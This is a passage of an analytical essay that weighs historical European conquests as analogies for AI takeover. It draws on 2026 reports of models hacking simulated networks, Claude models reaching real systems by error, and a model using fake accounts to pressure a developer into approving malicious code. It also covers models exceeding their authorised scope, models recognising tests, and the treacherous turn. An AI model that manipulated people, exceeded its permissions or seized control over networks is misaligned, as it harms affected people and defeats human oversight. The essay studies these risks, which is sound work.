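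As in the lag model, a short delay can mean a large gap if the leader improves quickly. In Raschka's figures, the leading closed model scored 368 and Kimi 337, so the best score had risen 31 points in 93 days. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true delay longer.

Still, these delays are much shorter than the roughly ninety years the Ottomans took to adopt the bayonet. A lead of a few months would be enough for a takeover only if AI systems could turn it into lasting control far faster than any European power did.

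The lead could grow if AI systems speed up AI research and the leading company benefits most. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluation group METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from automated research was low for Anthropic's models of July 2026. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

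### Can hacking become rule?

If ships explain European success, an AI system with an edge in one field would probably gain footholds rather than control. Cybersecurity is the best current candidate for such a field.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described how two OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, although the network's designers had not planted a way in. In April, the best model had only just managed to break into a small, weakly defended network. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) notes that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168.

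The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The network had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. GPT-6 Astra did less well in a test on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that it solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, up from 17 percent for an earlier model, but none in the top category, "Elite".

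AI systems have also gained footholds in the real world. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests. The test instructions told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

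These results show that current models can gain access to computer systems, but not that they could keep it. A Portuguese fort survived a siege only while ships could supply it. A comparable test for AI would have defenders change passwords, disconnect machines and restore backups while the model tried to keep its access.

But the comparison with sea power may understate the danger. The Mughal emperors drew most of their income from land, which an enemy fleet could not reach. Banks, power grids and armies now depend on computer networks, so an AI system that dominated those networks could do much more than tax passing trade.

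### Would it need a disaster?

If epidemics were the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas, a small advantage would usually not be enough by itself, and an AI takeover would need something to weaken people first. The pandemic that worried Barnett fits this pattern well, because smallpox spared most Spaniards and AI systems cannot catch diseases. A war or financial collapse might also weaken people enough if it left governments unable to coordinate.

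AI could contribute to the shock itself. Spaniards brought smallpox to Mexico unintentionally, and AI systems could likewise help people cause a disaster that no AI system had planned. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company has seen concerning results in trials of how much its models help people with biology and has blocked potential attempts to use them for bioweapons.

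A company cannot block such requests to an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did not refuse any of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. A model that does not refuse may still not help enough to cause an epidemic, so this finding is better evidence about safeguards than about the size of the danger.

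A very deadly pandemic would also harm the AI systems, since they rely on power stations and data centres that people run. A milder shock that divided people, as the Inca civil war did, might suit a takeover better. If this explanation is right, preparing for pandemics and keeping governments working in a crisis would reduce the risk of takeover even if nobody learned to make AI systems more trustworthy.

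Disease also helped Spain after its victories by keeping the conquered population from recovering. The closest parallel in AI may be a gradual loss of human skills. If few people could still run a bank or a power grid without AI, regaining control would be hard even after people noticed the problem.

### What people give AI systems

If early European expansion depended mainly on local allies, a modest advantage may be enough to prevail, because newcomers only have to tip a contest that is already close. The Spaniards, for example, were useful to Tlaxcala because it already had a powerful enemy. If the same holds for AI, the balance of power between human rivals would matter as much as the AI's capabilities.

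People already give AI systems a lot of work for commercial reasons. Mowshowitz's article includes a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that Claude now "leads" 26 percent of AI development tasks. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei considers this ordinary business. Leading a task is far from controlling a company, and staff can still take the work back. But the example shows that AI systems can gain responsibility without persuading anyone, because people expect to profit from delegating.

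As in the alliance game, a company that refuses to delegate may lose ground to rivals that delegate, so one refusal achieves little unless others refuse too. People could still block this route to takeover, most reliably through agreements that let rivals check on one another.

There is much less evidence that AI systems can win people over for purposes of their own. In the clearest recent case, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer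 to approve malicious code.

This shows that a model may try to manipulate people, but one incident is weak evidence of how often it would succeed. Deception also differs from an alliance, which people can stop by refusing it. Tlaxcala's leaders knew that the Spaniards were strangers with aims of their own, and decided to help them anyway. A developer who mistakes one AI system for several colleagues has made no such decision, and can't stop the deception without noticing it.

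### Obedience while weak

The English company begged Aurangzeb's pardon in 1690 and was collecting Bengal's taxes by 1765. If deference explains how Europeans survived in Asia, good behaviour by a weak party is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

The company's history suggests that an AI system's conduct could change with its opportunities, without any hidden plan that a test could have found earlier. Nobody in 1690 was secretly planning to rule Bengal. The company's employees behaved differently two generations later because Mughal power had collapsed and they could make fortunes. This is a simpler possibility than the "treacherous turn" that many writers on AI worry about. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses that term for a system that cooperates while weak and acts on its real aims once it is strong enough.

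Recent models behave better in some tests. In one OpenAI test, a model faces a difficult or impossible task that may lead it to exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Training may have worked, or newer models may be better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains newer models' better behaviour in AISI's tests.

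*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control. Training may teach models only to score well on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists two related limits of its own assessment: models may notice tests more often than the company believes, and their tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

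Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July 2026 was low, but they give the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. A Mughal official in 1690 could have judged the English a low risk for much the same reason, and he would have been right at the time. The review was brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it assesses the company's argument without adding new tests. If its reasoning is correct, the main reason for the low risk will weaken as models become more capable.

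Bad behaviour is more informative than good behaviour, because a trustworthy model and an untrustworthy one might both obey while they are weak and watched. A model that exceeds its instructions in a fifth of its test runs has shown a real fault, whatever its capabilities. The Dutch East India Company submitted to the shogun at Nagasaki while conquering the Spice Islands, and its conduct where it was strong was the best guide to what it would do with more power. This suggests examining how a model behaves in situations where it is already strong.

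### Revisionism cuts both ways

The revisionist view of European expansion might appeal to someone who doubts that AI will take over. If Europeans could not beat the Mughals despite having better ships, and could not conquer Ndongo with their weapons, then a capability gap need not lead to conquest.

But revisionists also deny that Europeans needed general military superiority to expand, which suggests that people may not be safe even if AI systems have no large lead. At Plassey, for example, a plot did more than weapons to give a trading company its first hold on Bengal. This half of the argument has weaker support, because Clive's troops and the Spaniards in the Americas still had some military advantage.

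Revisionist history could raise or lower someone's overall estimate of the chance of AI takeover, depending on how likely she thinks a large capability gap is. Suppose she puts the chance of takeover at 40 percent if a large gap opens and 1 percent if it doesn't. Revisionist history should bring these numbers closer together, perhaps to 25 and 5 percent. Her overall estimate would then fall from 20.5 to 15 percent if she thinks a large gap is 50 percent likely, but rise from 4.9 to 7 percent if she thinks it is 10 percent likely.

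If the revisionists are right that early European expansion rested on local collaboration, the size of the capability gap between AI and humans is a less useful warning sign. Divisions among people, and how much authority they give AI systems, deserve more attention.

### How AI differs from the conquistadors

Anyone who controls an AI model can run as many copies as the available hardware allows, so a small force need not wait for reinforcements from overseas, as Pizarro did. Copying also helps defenders, who can now get a similar open-weight model within months, while the peoples of the Americas took generations to acquire horses and guns in quantity. But attackers can use the same models, and The Next Web points out that no company can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it.

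AI systems also work much faster than any army. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median time, a model with a 93-day lead could break into about 145 networks like AISI's one after another, and many more if copies worked in parallel. Defenders can use AI too, but they often have to wait for people. Epoch AI found that an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Anything that requires factories or soldiers would still take much longer, and lasting control of the world would require many of both.

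AI depends on human infrastructure more than the conquistadors did. Cortés's men could eat local food and raise families in Mexico. An AI system needs chips, electricity and data centres that people produce and maintain, so people could in principle shut it down, much as Chinese officials could starve Macau by closing a gate. However, those officials rarely wanted to close it, because the trade was profitable. People who rely on AI for their income might hesitate for the same reason, and a model with copies in many countries could not be stopped by shutting it down in one place.

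The most hopeful difference is that people design AI systems. AI companies can, to some extent, choose a system's aims, rehearse its deployment thousands of times and read a record of what it has done, none of which an Aztec ruler could do with Cortés. They can also slow down when the results are bad. Cotra writes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing one form of training to improve safety after the recent incidents.

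This control is easy to overrate, though. The East India Company's directors hired Clive and wrote his instructions, but they were months away by ship and could not stop him from enriching himself in Bengal. Other people also suffered more than the directors did. A few AI companies decide how models behave, while the risk of takeover falls on everyone, so the companies may accept more risk than other people would.

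### How far a few cases should move a probability

Kokotajlo wrote that his cases don't "prove anything about AI", even if they are suggestive. Probability theory helps to show how suggestive they are. The conquests can indirectly raise the probability of AI takeover by making it more probable that small forces with a modest advantage can often take over much larger societies.

The following example is purely illustrative, and all the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that the general claim starts at 50 percent and AI takeover at 10 percent. (For comparison, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports a higher figure for a more extreme outcome.)

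If the general claim is true, a search through history has a 90 percent chance of turning up three conquests like those of Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque. If it is false, the chance is still 60 percent, because history is long and people remember the winners. By Bayes' rule, finding them raises the claim's probability to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

Suppose AI takeover has a 12 percent chance if the general claim is true and an 8 percent chance if it is false. The two figures are close because AI systems differ so much from conquistadors. The new estimate is 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 8% = 10.4%, up from 10%.

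The next table varies both assumptions. The lower row applies if the conquests would be three times as likely to turn up if the general claim were true as if it were false, for example 90 percent against 30. The last column applies if the history of human conquest is a much better guide to AI.

| How much likelier the conquests are if the claim is true | Takeover at 12% if the claim is true, 8% if false | Takeover at 18% if true, 2% if false |
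|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 10.4% | 11.6% |
| 3 times | 11.0% | 14.0% |

The estimate moves noticeably only when the evidence is strong and the analogy is close. Adding more cases of conquest would not help much, because the differences between AI and conquistadors limit their effect on the estimate. In the middle column, even certainty about the general claim would raise the estimate only to 12 percent. Tests of AI systems avoid this limit because they don't depend on the analogy.

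The conquests should matter more to anyone who thinks an AI can't take over unless it starts with more power than everyone else combined. One clear counterexample refutes a universal claim like that, but Cortés is a counterexample only if we don't count his local allies as part of his power.
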